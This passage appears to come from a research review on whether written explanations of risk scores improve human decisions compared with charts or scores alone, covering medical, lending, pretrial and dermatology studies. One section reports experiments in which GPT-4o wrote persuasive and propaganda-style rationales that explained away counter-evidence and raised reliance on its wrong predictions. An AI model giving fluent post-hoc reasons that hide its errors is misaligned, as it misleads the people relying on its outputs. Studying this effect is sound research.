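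Implausible factors are harder to deal with. Several doctors in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues commented that the factors in the explanations made no physiological sense. New wording will help if the old wording misdescribed the factor, as "protective" did. But if the description is correct, softer wording only hides the problem, and somebody has to find out why the model uses the factor. For instance, missing dates of birth might be common among parents who have had little contact with the agency. If so, the explanation could mention it. If nobody can find a good reason for using the factor, the developers should consider removing it. A screening team can't do this research in ten minutes, so operators should have a way to report a strange factor to people who can investigate it.

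Nagendran and colleagues point out a problem with expecting every factor to look plausible. A model may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss, and doctors are least likely to believe those patterns. An operator can't tell from a list whether a surprising factor reflects a real pattern or a mistake.

Finally, operators complain that models leave out relevant facts. Some screeners trusted the *Sibyl* score less because it left out something important, such as whether an open case had already dealt with the complaint. Nine of the 14 Australian clinicians wanted the system to include the patient's history and other illnesses, and in children's wards that could include the parents' concerns. Attribution methods only divide a score among the factors in the model, so even a well-written list of contributions cannot include a missing factor.

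It can help to add a sentence about what the score leaves out. In the Colorado trial, the model did not use the allegation that had just come in, which was often the most important fact about the case. The sentence "This score does not take today's allegation into account" would be true of every family, so a designer would have to write and check it only once. New screeners would also learn from it that they still have to weigh the allegation separately, which experienced screeners already know.

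## Is text easier to understand than a chart?

An operator who can't make sense of a bar chart of SHAP values might do better with a few sentences. Researchers have compared text with charts in several fields, but some studies measured people's decisions, some measured whether they could answer questions correctly, and some measured only which format they liked.

The best evidence on decisions comes from experiments in intensive care and weather forecasting. The texts in these experiments summarise data about a patient or the weather rather than explain a score or its factors, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations.

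### Graphs and summaries in neonatal intensive care

Monitors in a neonatal intensive care unit continuously record a baby's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood gases, which staff see as lines on a screen. Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, gave 40 doctors and nurses records of about 40 minutes each, half as graphs and half as written summaries. For each baby, they chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18. They chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and took no longer, but most said they preferred the graphs.

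Two experts had written those summaries, and some took several hours to write, so no ward could produce them routinely. A later experiment therefore added text generated by a computer program called BT-45. In *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008), 35 staff in Edinburgh each judged 24 records, each covering about 45 minutes. They saw eight as graphs, eight as text written by experts and eight as text generated by the program. The score for a record was the share of the appropriate actions that a person chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones. Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

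| Average score | Graphs | Experts' text | Computer's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All staff | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The overall difference among the three formats just missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). In separate comparisons, the experts' text did significantly better than both the graphs and the computer's text, and the computer's text and the graphs did not differ detectably. The junior nurses seem to have gained most from the experts' text, but there were only eight of them.

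The computer's text only tied with the graphs, but this result slightly favours text, because the staff used such graphs every day and had never worked with the program's summaries. The experts' text did better, but the three clinicians who wrote it had also decided which actions counted as appropriate. They tried to leave out medical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the text for it, but they still had to choose which changes to mention and would naturally choose the ones they thought important. Their text may therefore have done better partly because it led readers to the writers' own view of the case.

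### What the experts chose to mention

The computer's text and the experts' text were both prose, so prose alone can't explain why the experts' text worked better. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues compared the texts to find out why. In one record, the experts wrote "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down over the 45 minutes" (T2 is the toe temperature), and gave the fall as 34 to 33.3°C. BT-45 listed a chest temperature of 36.4°C and a toe temperature of 34.0°C, and reported the fall in toe temperature in a later paragraph. The facts are almost the same, but the experts put the two temperatures side by side and told the reader that the central one was fine.

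BT-45 chose events by their medical importance and gave little importance to readings it classed as sensor faults. This is sensible when a baby needs treatment, but in some records the right response was to adjust the monitoring equipment, so staff needed to know about the faults. In one of these records, the experts reported "several episodes of artefact in the oxygen saturation trace", but BT-45 reported none.

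Leaving events out also made some of the program's text confusing. BT-45 wrote that a baby's blood oxygen suddenly decreased to 8.1 and then that it suddenly decreased to 9.3. Staff complained that the sequence made no sense. The reading had jumped to about 19 in between, but BT-45 had correctly treated the jump as a fault and omitted it.

| Main action the record called for | Experts' text | Computer's text |
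|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Adjust airway pressure | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The experts' whole advantage comes from the first three rows. Over the other five, the computer's text averaged 0.34 and the experts' 0.30. Each action had only three records, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern fits the faults that Reiter and colleagues found in BT-45. It ignored faulty sensors, treated the two temperatures separately, and gave no overview of a period when little happened.

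Reiter and colleagues attribute much of this to poor narrative, since the experts were better at linking related events into one account. The choice of events could equally explain it. The experts and the program mostly mentioned different events, with an average overlap of 0.21 on a scale where 1 would mean the same events. Staff never saw the experts' selection written in the program's style, or the program's selection written in the experts' style, so we can't separate the two explanations.

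### A weather forecast in words

In *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) had 442 adults play an online game. Players read rain and temperature forecasts for two places, chose where to send an ice-cream seller, and stated how confident they were. Confident players won more if they chose correctly and lost money if they didn't.

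Some players saw graphs of the probabilities, some saw text, and some saw both. A program wrote the text in one of two styles. The first was based on the World Meteorological Organization's guidelines, and the second imitated television forecasters. For sunny intervals with a 30% chance of rain, the first style gave "Sunny intervals with rain being possible - less likely than not", and the second gave "Mainly dry with sunny spells".

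| | Average winnings | Average confidence | Average winnings, women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 81 | 78.5% | 61 |
| Text | 101 | 66.0% | 114 |
| Graphs and text | 118 | 83.7% | 118 |

Players who had both formats won significantly more than players who had only graphs. Players with text alone won 25% more than players with graphs, but Gkatzia and colleagues give no significance test of that difference across all players. Players did about equally well with either style of text, even though the television style left out the chance of rain.

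Nearly all of the gain came from women, while men won about the same amount in every format. This result is for one subgroup in one game and needs to be repeated with new players. *Data-to-Text Generation Improves Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, 2017) reanalysed the same 442 adults, so it is not an independent test.

Players who read only text were the least confident, and cautious players lose less when it rains because they stake less. Some of the text-only players' advantage in winnings over the players with graphs may therefore come from caution rather than from sending the seller to better places. This matters for risk scores because a GP has to either refer the patient or not, and can't stake less on the decision.

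Turning probabilities into phrases also loses information that operators may need. In the scheme that Gkatzia and colleagues used, "very unlikely" covers everything from 1% to 9%. Two of the fictitious patients in the QCancer experiment by Rago and colleagues had risks of 1.11% and 8.27%. Both would be "very unlikely" to have cancer, although only the second is above the 3% threshold for referral.

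### One cancer score in three formats

In a study of 94 members of the public and 69 medical students in Britain, Rago and colleagues compared formats for explaining a real risk score.

All participants saw SHAP charts for two patients. For two other patients, half saw a chart of the figures from one-at-a-time removal, and the other half saw the same figures in words, in a list like the one for Joyce Acorn. The table gives their average ratings out of 10.

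| Average rating | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 | 4.82 | lowest |
| Removal chart | 5.49 | 6.81 | 5.06 | 6.03 |
| Removal text | 6.55 | 6.73 | 5.41 | 5.66 |

(For the students' trust in the SHAP chart, Rago and colleagues print 6.73, which must be a slip, because they also describe it as the lowest of the three.)

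Comparing the last two rows is the cleanest test of format, because their figures are identical. Members of the public who saw the text rated their understanding 1.06 points higher than those who saw the chart (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.94). Replacing SHAP with the simpler removal method made no difference to their ratings when both were shown as charts. Rago and colleagues conclude from results like these that format is often more important than content.

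The students' ratings don't support this conclusion nearly as well. They rated the removal text and the removal chart almost the same for understanding. The text scored 0.67 points higher than the SHAP chart, and the removal chart scored 0.51 points higher. Only the first difference was statistically significant, but the two are too close to be evidence of an advantage for text. On trust, the students rated the removal chart significantly higher than the SHAP chart, but didn't rate the text significantly higher than the SHAP chart. The public's ratings showed the reverse. With samples of this size, I'd expect some of these results to flip if someone repeated the experiment.

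The only objective test of understanding can't show whether text is clearer than a chart, because Rago and colleagues pooled the answers for the removal text and the removal chart. Participants had to choose the correct meaning of a factor's percentage, and guessing would give them a 25% chance of being right. A typical member of the public had about a 24% chance of being right for the removal figures and about 32% for SHAP. For the students, the chances were about 39% for the removal figures and 24% for SHAP.

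These results are worse than they first appear, because a note above every chart and list explained what the percentages meant, and the question came on the next page. People mostly failed to recognise the answer they had just read, even though they had rated their understanding above the middle of the scale.

They were much better at finding the most important factor, which 72% of the public participants and 86% of the students named correctly for at least three of their four patients. Both formats apparently convey which factor matters most but not what its number means. The experiment didn't include any decisions, so it can't show whether this failure matters to a doctor.

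### Stories and plots

The removal text listed each factor on its own line. Martens and colleagues instead tested connected prose, using narratives that GPT-4 wrote about SHAP values. They surveyed 66 lay readers, who judged the narrative a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of their answers. The readers saw no charts, so the survey doesn't show that narratives are more convincing than charts.

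Data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values and a plot, were less impressed. They found the narratives convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% said the narratives made them more confident in their understanding, but 91.7% expected the narratives to do this for a general audience. Six thought the narratives added little to what the plot already showed.

Another survey did compare the formats. Sixty-eight people played the role of a bank employee and answered four questions about loan applicants, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP plot.

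| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two factors be likely to affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

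The gap on the first question is very large, but the narratives had an advantage because GPT-4 had to end each one with a summary, which is what the question asked for. A plot with a one-sentence caption might have done as well. The gap on the second question is smaller but more interesting, because the question concerns how the model would respond to a change. The gap on the third could easily be chance. Each question also used a different applicant, so one format may have had some of the easier cases.

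On the last question, people agreed with the model equally often in both formats, so there is no sign that better understanding changed their decisions.

People also misjudged how long the narratives took them. In this survey, 72.1% favoured the narratives for speed, yet answers took 10.6% longer on average with a narrative than with a plot. The difference was about six seconds on a question that took a minute, and it wasn't statistically significant.

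*LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024), the pilot study that preceded Explingo, collected only opinions. Twenty people saw narratives and bar charts about house prices and students' results. Twelve preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the charts and four had no preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the narratives scored 4.55 for clarity and the charts 3.57. For sufficient detail, the scores were 4.17 and 2.99.

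Zytek and colleagues rated 180 narratives and used the best in the pilot, so the ones people saw were not typical. They gave higher ratings to narratives that compared a house with the average or suggested why a factor might matter, so the chosen narratives probably contained facts and guesses that the charts lacked. This may be why people called the narratives more detailed.

Participants also agreed more strongly that the narratives helped them know when to trust the algorithm (3.86 against 3.09). But three contributions seem unlikely to help with this, whether presented as text or as a chart.

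### Readers who prefer the chart

Readers don't always prefer text. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Szymanski and others in which lay readers preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than written ones. Like the neonatal staff, these readers preferred the format that served them worse. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues later evaluated a combination of the two formats alongside each one alone in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*. Combining them is a natural remedy, because readers keep the chart they like and a sentence beside it can correct a misreading.

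The German cardiologists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed also ranked a bar chart first, though a narrative wasn't among their options. Specialists who read charts every day have less to gain from seeing the same information in words. Skill at reading graphs also varies within a profession. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Febretti (2014) gave nurses patient data and evidence as text, tables or graphs. The format affected how efficiently they made decisions, and their ability to read graphs influenced this. The experiments above suggest that many nurses would choose badly if a hospital let them pick their own format.

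Written explanations may also be less effective than conversation. Rago and colleagues cite work by Schmude and others, who found that people understood and liked written explanations less than dialogues and interactive explanations. This fits Miller's case for interactive explanations.

### What changed along with the format

Most of these experiments changed other things along with the format, most obviously length. The experts' summaries of the babies' records were longer than the program's, and the loan narratives ran to as many as eight sentences. Longer text can hold more information and keep people on a case for longer. Martens and colleagues found that people who spent more time on a narrative answered more accurately, and took this as a benefit of reading it. But their estimate was practically the same for the plots (0.00061 per second) as for the narratives (0.00059), although only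 the estimate for the narratives was statistically significant. Perhaps careful people take longer and get more right. In the neonatal experiments, time can't explain text's advantage, since staff were about as quick with text as with graphs.

Added knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation. A narrative may state that a missed payment is a warning sign, while a chart shows only a bar beside the words "missed payment". A reader with no experience of lending would learn something from the narrative even if it were badly written. An experienced loan officer probably wouldn't, which may be one reason the data scientists expected the narratives to help other people more than themselves. The added statement could also be wrong, and none of these surveys tested whether readers would notice.

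The narratives were also simpler than the plots because they covered only the most important factors, whereas a SHAP plot gives every factor a value, and the loan data have twenty factors. Leaving out fifteen small bars might have helped readers as much as adding sentences did. However, some lay readers complained that the narratives covered too few factors.

Only the comparison between the removal chart and the removal text kept the facts nearly constant. In that comparison, text raised the public's ratings of their own understanding by about one point out of ten but had no effect on the students' ratings. This is the best available estimate of what words alone contribute to explaining a score, though it covers only how well people felt they understood. The neonatal experiments measured something more important, but in them the computer's text, which lacked the experts' choices about what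 to mention, did no better than the graphs.

A better experiment would vary the facts and the format separately. In the loan example, one group could see two bars, for the missed payment and the card balance, and another could read the same two figures in a sentence. Two more groups could get either the bars or the sentence, plus a line stating that the risk would be only 5% without the high card balance. If the added line helped both groups equally, lenders could put it under their existing chart without needing a language model to write it.

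## Does a text explanation improve decisions beyond the score alone?

In a survey by Martens and colleagues, narratives helped participants playing bank employees identify the reasons for an assessment, but they agreed with the model exactly as often as when they saw a plot. Every participant had an explanation, so the survey can't show whether explaining a score improves decisions. Testing that also requires a group that sees only the score.

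Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, show how a study could wrongly credit an explanation for better decisions if no group sees the prediction alone. They asked people to judge from twelve recorded facts whether somebody had a high income. People who saw a model's prediction and an explanation of it did significantly better than people with no help, but their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who saw only the prediction.

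### Reasons as rules and lists

Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 people online. Half of them judged incomes, and the other half judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person judged 50 cases. The explanations were short if-then rules called anchors. Meeting an anchor's conditions is enough to determine the prediction, whatever the person's other factors are. A made-up example is "if the defendant is over 45 and has no prior arrests, then predict no reoffending".

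On the reoffending data, the three groups' accuracy did not differ detectably. The model was right only 68% of the time and people without help 63.7%, so it could improve their accuracy only a little. On the income data, the model was right 82% of the time. In both tasks, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules did not make them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the model's help were more accurate than the model. Ten of those 14 saw reoffending predictions without a rule, and three saw them with one.

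Alufaisan and colleagues say that a lack of statistical power doesn't explain the result, which is fair for large benefits. They planned the experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a medium-sized effect would be a gain of about five points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of one or two points, which might still matter to a lender making thousands of decisions.

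Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people for probabilities, which is closer to how operators use a risk score. In their analysis, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested before trial or fail to appear in court, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases. One group also saw the model's percentage, and another saw the percentage with a list of the factors that notably raised or lowered it.

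The table gives 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| What people had | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score, and the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| (The model by itself) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The group shown the list of factors did not differ significantly from the score-alone group in either task. Green and Chen had hoped the list would stop people from double-counting factors the model had already included. If it did, the benefit was too small to show up in the results.

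Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the score helped, without any explanation. The gain over showing the score alone was small but statistically significant in both tasks. These people's first estimates were also better than those of people who never saw the model, so they seem to have learned from its earlier answers.

One result favours the list. In the loan task, people who had it relied on the score more when the score was more accurate, which no other group in either task did. But in the pretrial task, people who had the list relied on the score more when it was less accurate, as did people who had the score alone. Green and Chen ran ten such tests, so one favourable result could easily be chance. The list also didn't eliminate bias, since people who had it still tended to rate black defendants as riskier than the model did and white defendants as less risky.

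### What pooling the experiments adds

A single experiment can miss a small benefit, so it helps to combine several. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) narrowed 393 records to nine articles that reported accuracy in comparable ways. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among people.

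| Comparison | Comparisons pooled | People | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained prediction against no help | 33 | 5,083 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 11 | 999 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points, as it did for Alufaisan and colleagues, then explained predictions raise accuracy by about 6.5 points over no help and by less than one point over the prediction alone. The true average for the second comparison could be anything from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 3. Individual experiments could vary much more. Schemmer and colleagues expect the true effect in a new study to fall anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations, so an explanation could make decisions noticeably better or worse, depending on the setting.

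Six of the nine articles compared an explained prediction with the prediction alone, and three of those six used photographs or online comments rather than tables of factors. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a display of the model's certainty as an explanation, although it shows people only how far to trust the prediction, not the reasons for it.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reviews 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Across 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with explained predictions than with predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real gain may be even smaller.

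Haag also compared three types of explanation: contributions of factors, changes that would alter the prediction, and similar cases. The type alone made no significant difference to people's performance. We can learn little about prose from this comparison, because a bar chart of SHAP values and a paragraph about the same values both give the contributions of factors.

### GPT-4o explains its own predictions

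Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested prose explanations directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Three of them had also worked on the experiment with anchors, which had a similar design. They recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Half the groups judged whether American adults earned more than $108,000 a year (a $50,000 threshold in the original data, adjusted for inflation). The rest judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course.

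Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group in each task saw nothing else. The others also got a text from GPT-4o, which had received one of three instructions:

- give an explanation (the neutral text);
- give a brief explanation in a persuasive style;
- give a brief explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The texts were similar in length and reading difficulty. They appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping them. People then chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned whether they were right. Each person did six practice cases and 20 real ones. The correct answer was "yes" or "pass" in half of the real cases.

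One case was a 28-year-old married woman who worked 28 hours a week as an executive and had made about $32,000 in capital gains. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. Her short working week is the most obvious reason to doubt this, but all three texts explained it away. The neutral text said that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, the persuasive text said that the short hours might mean a high hourly wage, and the propaganda text called the hours "a strategic choice" and her degree "a sword of triumph". The neutral text was by far the most sensible, but it too argued for the prediction and didn't help readers see how the prediction might be wrong.

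Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions (p = 0.44). Marusich and colleagues had predicted that persuasive texts would make people less accurate, but they found no evidence of this. The match between people's confidence and their accuracy did not change noticeably either.

People followed the predictions more often when they had the neutral text than when they had the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The difference, calculated from the test statistic, was a little under half a standard deviation. The persuasive text had a similar but less certain effect (p < 0.09), and the propaganda text seems to have had less effect than the neutral one. Marusich and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that reliance would rise with persuasiveness. Perhaps the propaganda text had less effect because people recognized it as propaganda.

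To find out why people relied on GPT-4o more without becoming more accurate, the researchers split the cases by whether its prediction was right. People who saw only the prediction followed it clearly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the groups that also saw text, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This pattern would explain why accuracy stayed about the same, but the researchers had not planned the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result for overall reliance.

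Two other unplanned comparisons also give little support to persuasive texts. People took much longer to answer after reading the propaganda, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared. Of the 80 people with the prediction alone, 24 were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 25 with the neutral text, 18 with the persuasive text and 19 with the propaganda, but these differences in accuracy are not statistically significant.

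The experiment can't rule out a small effect of text on accuracy. Each person judged only 20 cases, so luck alone would spread people's scores by about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two groups of 80 is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Suppose a text made people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, and the model was right 70% of the time. Accuracy would rise by 2 points just because people deferred more, and this experiment would probably miss it.

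A bigger difficulty in applying the result to risk scores is that GPT-4o made the prediction and wrote the reasons in a single reply. It had no SHAP values to describe, and its stated reasons may have had little to do with how it reached the prediction. The experiment therefore applies most directly to an operator who asks a chatbot for both an answer and the reasons. It applies less directly to a lender that has a language model describe a separate scoring model, because the lender can at least check the text against the scoring model's attributions.

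The closest test of that arrangement is Kornowicz's small experiment on estimating incomes, in which GPT-4o put SHAP values into words. People who saw the model's estimate with this explanation did no better than people who saw the estimate alone. This gives no reason to think that describing real attributions would work better than having GPT-4o explain its own output.

A newer language model isn't an obvious remedy either. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the three styles differed from one another in much the same way. They don't expect very different results from repeating the study with these models, though nobody can be sure without running it.

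They also mention their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when shown how uncertain a prediction was than when shown the prediction alone. That makes sense, because someone deciding whether to follow a prediction needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which a list of reasons for it doesn't usually show.

### Doctors ordering blood before surgery

The most encouraging result for text comes from a hospital setting. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision about a written case, saw a computer's advice and then decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Each form had six cases, and the order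 varied to balance out practice effects.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Usability out of 100, all doctors | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

(Residents are doctors in specialist training, fellows have finished it and are training further, and faculty are the senior staff.)

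Across all the doctors, the weight of advice works out at about 0.50, 0.61 and 0.74. Doctors moved about half of the way to the advice with the result only, and about three quarters of the way with the clinical explanation. They also trusted the system more with the clinical explanation and were more satisfied with the explanation they got. For doctors in emergency departments, the weight rose from 0.43 to 0.83, but for those in surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be chance.

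Accepting more of the advice improves decisions only if the advice is good. Suppose a doctor plans to order two units of blood and the computer recommends six. At a weight of 0.50, the doctor orders four. At 0.74, the weight with the clinical explanation, the doctor orders about five. The explanation has then halved the error if the patient needs six units, from two units to one, but doubled it if the patient needs three, from one unit to two. The weight of advice is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the explanation improved judgement or only increased acceptance.

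When shown only the result, faculty gave the advice much less weight than junior doctors did. With the clinical explanation, the gap disappeared. This is an improvement if faculty had been too reluctant to take the advice, but if they were reluctant because of something the computer hadn't taken into account, the explanation may have led them to set aside useful experience.

The lesson for hospitals also depends on what the clinical text said and who wrote it. A sentence like "Her haemoglobin is low and this operation often causes heavy bleeding" contains medical knowledge that a bar labelled "haemoglobin" does not. If a specialist wrote such sentences for each case, doctors may have been responding to a colleague's opinion, and a program that only narrates SHAP values might not persuade them as well. The text also always accompanied the SHAP values, so doctors who read it had more information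 as well as a different format.

Acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability in this experiment. This could be because the explanation helped doctors recognise good advice, or because a fluent explanation made any advice more attractive, as the neutral texts from GPT-4o seem to have done.

### Decisions about real people

None of these experiments tested a written explanation on a decision that affected a real person. Grimon and Mills randomised access to risk scores in real child protection cases, so a similar trial of written explanations is possible.

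*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports another such trial, which it presents as the first of its kind, involving a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must post cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the results of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that many American courts use, and a recommendation based on it. In the other cases, the judge received neither.

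The assessment is a kind of scorecard. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to counterfactual explanations of the assessment, describes how it gives each risk factor a whole-number weight and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6. One score is for the risk of failing to appear in court and the other is for the risk of a new crime. A separate set of rules, which varies by place, turns the scores into a recommendation. A court could therefore explain a score faithfully in a sentence or two, without SHAP or a language model.

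*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the Dane County trial to develop a statistical method for measuring whether algorithmic recommendations make a judge's decisions more accurate. The trial compared cases where the judge saw the score and recommendation with cases where the judge saw neither, so it can't show what an explanation would add. Testing that would have required also showing the judge the reasons for the score in some randomly chosen cases.

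### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would have two parts and use people who make such decisions for a living. In the first part, loan officers would judge past applications whose outcomes the lender already knows. Green and Chen ran this kind of test with members of the public. They used only loans a lender had granted and defendants a court had released, because nobody can know whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

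For an applicant with a missed payment and a nearly full credit card, the groups might see the following.

| Group | What the loan officer sees besides the application |
|---|---|
| No score | Nothing |
| Score alone | Risk of default: 20% |
| Placebic text | The score, and "The model reached this figure by analysing the applicant's record." |
| List | The score, and two lines: "Without the missed payment: 4%" and "Without the high card balance: 5%" |
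| Prose | The score, and the same two facts in connected sentences |

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no useful information. If it raises reliance as much as the prose does, the prose probably works by sounding like a reason. If the list and the prose do equally well, the benefit comes from the facts rather than the sentences. Every group that sees a score would also see the lender's threshold and a note on what the model leaves out. Otherwise, officers who read the prose might do better only because no other group had this information.

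The main outcome should be the profit or loss the lender would have made from the decisions, because a bad loan usually costs more than a missed good one. The researchers should also report separately how often officers accept correct scores and how often they accept wrong ones, so that readers can tell whether officers are judging the scores or just deferring to them.

A 20% risk score isn't wrong just because the borrower repays, since four out of five such borrowers should. No explanation could have told the officer which one would default. The scores that matter most here are wrong for a reason the officer could find, such as a missed payment that was really a bank's failed transfer, with the bank's letter of apology in the file. The researchers could plant a few such errors in the past applications. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues did something similar in *Eye tracking insights into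 physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, where 19 intensive-care doctors received both safe and unsafe recommendations. They also tracked where the doctors looked, which is a good way to find out whether people read an explanation at all.

Planted errors should be about as common as errors are at work, perhaps two in every 50 applications. If half the scores were wrong, as in the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, loan officers would soon learn to distrust them, and their decisions in the trial would be a poor guide to their decisions at work.

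A trial needs many decisions to detect a small benefit or a change in how often officers catch rare errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 72%, each group would need about 8,000 independent decisions. But some officers are better than others, so decisions by the same officer aren't independent. The spread of scores in the group that predicted reoffending unaided in Alufaisan and colleagues' study suggests that this would nearly double the number, to about 15,000. If each officer judged 50 applications, each group would need 300 officers. With two planted errors per officer, the trial could also detect a rise in the share of those errors that officers catch from 30% to about 38%. Measuring profit might require still more decisions, because a few large defaults can dominate the total.

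Few lenders could spare 1,500 loan officers. About 160 would be enough if each officer judged 50 applications in each of the five conditions, but what officers learned from the explanations could then affect how they judged applications shown without one. Schemmer and colleagues excluded such designs from their analysis for this reason. A reasonable compromise would be for every officer to first judge some applications with the score alone, then judge the rest in a randomly chosen condition. The first set would show how good each officer was at the start, so the researchers could adjust for this and use fewer officers.

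The researchers would also want to know how far the score changed each answer. They could ask officers for a decision before showing them the score, but Green and Chen found that this step improves judgement by itself, so it might leave the explanation with less to improve. For most of their groups, Green and Chen instead measured the score's influence by comparing people's answers with the average answer to the same case from people who had no score. The researchers could make the same comparison using their own group without a score.

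A test on past applications can't show whether staff read the text when customers are waiting, so the second part of the trial would have to take place at work. Lending is a poor choice for this because the lender never learns what would have happened to the applicants it refused. Cancer referral is a better choice because if a patient has cancer, the diagnosis will usually be recorded eventually, whether or not the GP referred them at the first visit.

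A trial could randomly assign general practices to show their GPs either the QCancer score alone or the score with two or three checked sentences. Randomising practices would be better than randomising patients, because a GP who has read the reasons for one patient's score may remember them when seeing the next. The researchers would then count how many of the patients later diagnosed with cancer were referred at the first visit, and how many referrals it took to find each cancer. They couldn't plant errors in real patients' scores, so they would still need the past cases to learn how people deal with a wrong score.

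## When text exposes a model's error and when it hides it

An explanation can help an operator catch a wrong score by pointing to a faulty entry in the record. It can also hide the error by giving a plausible reason for the wrong score. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o's texts raised reliance on its wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. Experiments with photographs, scans and logic questions have had more varied results. Few resemble risk scoring, but the differences among them help show when text exposes a mistake.

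### Moles and melanomas

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked them to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics. The figures below come from the preprint. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

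The researchers chose each person's 12 photographs so that an image classifier predicted 10 of them correctly. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs, or a short text by the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without help.

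| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

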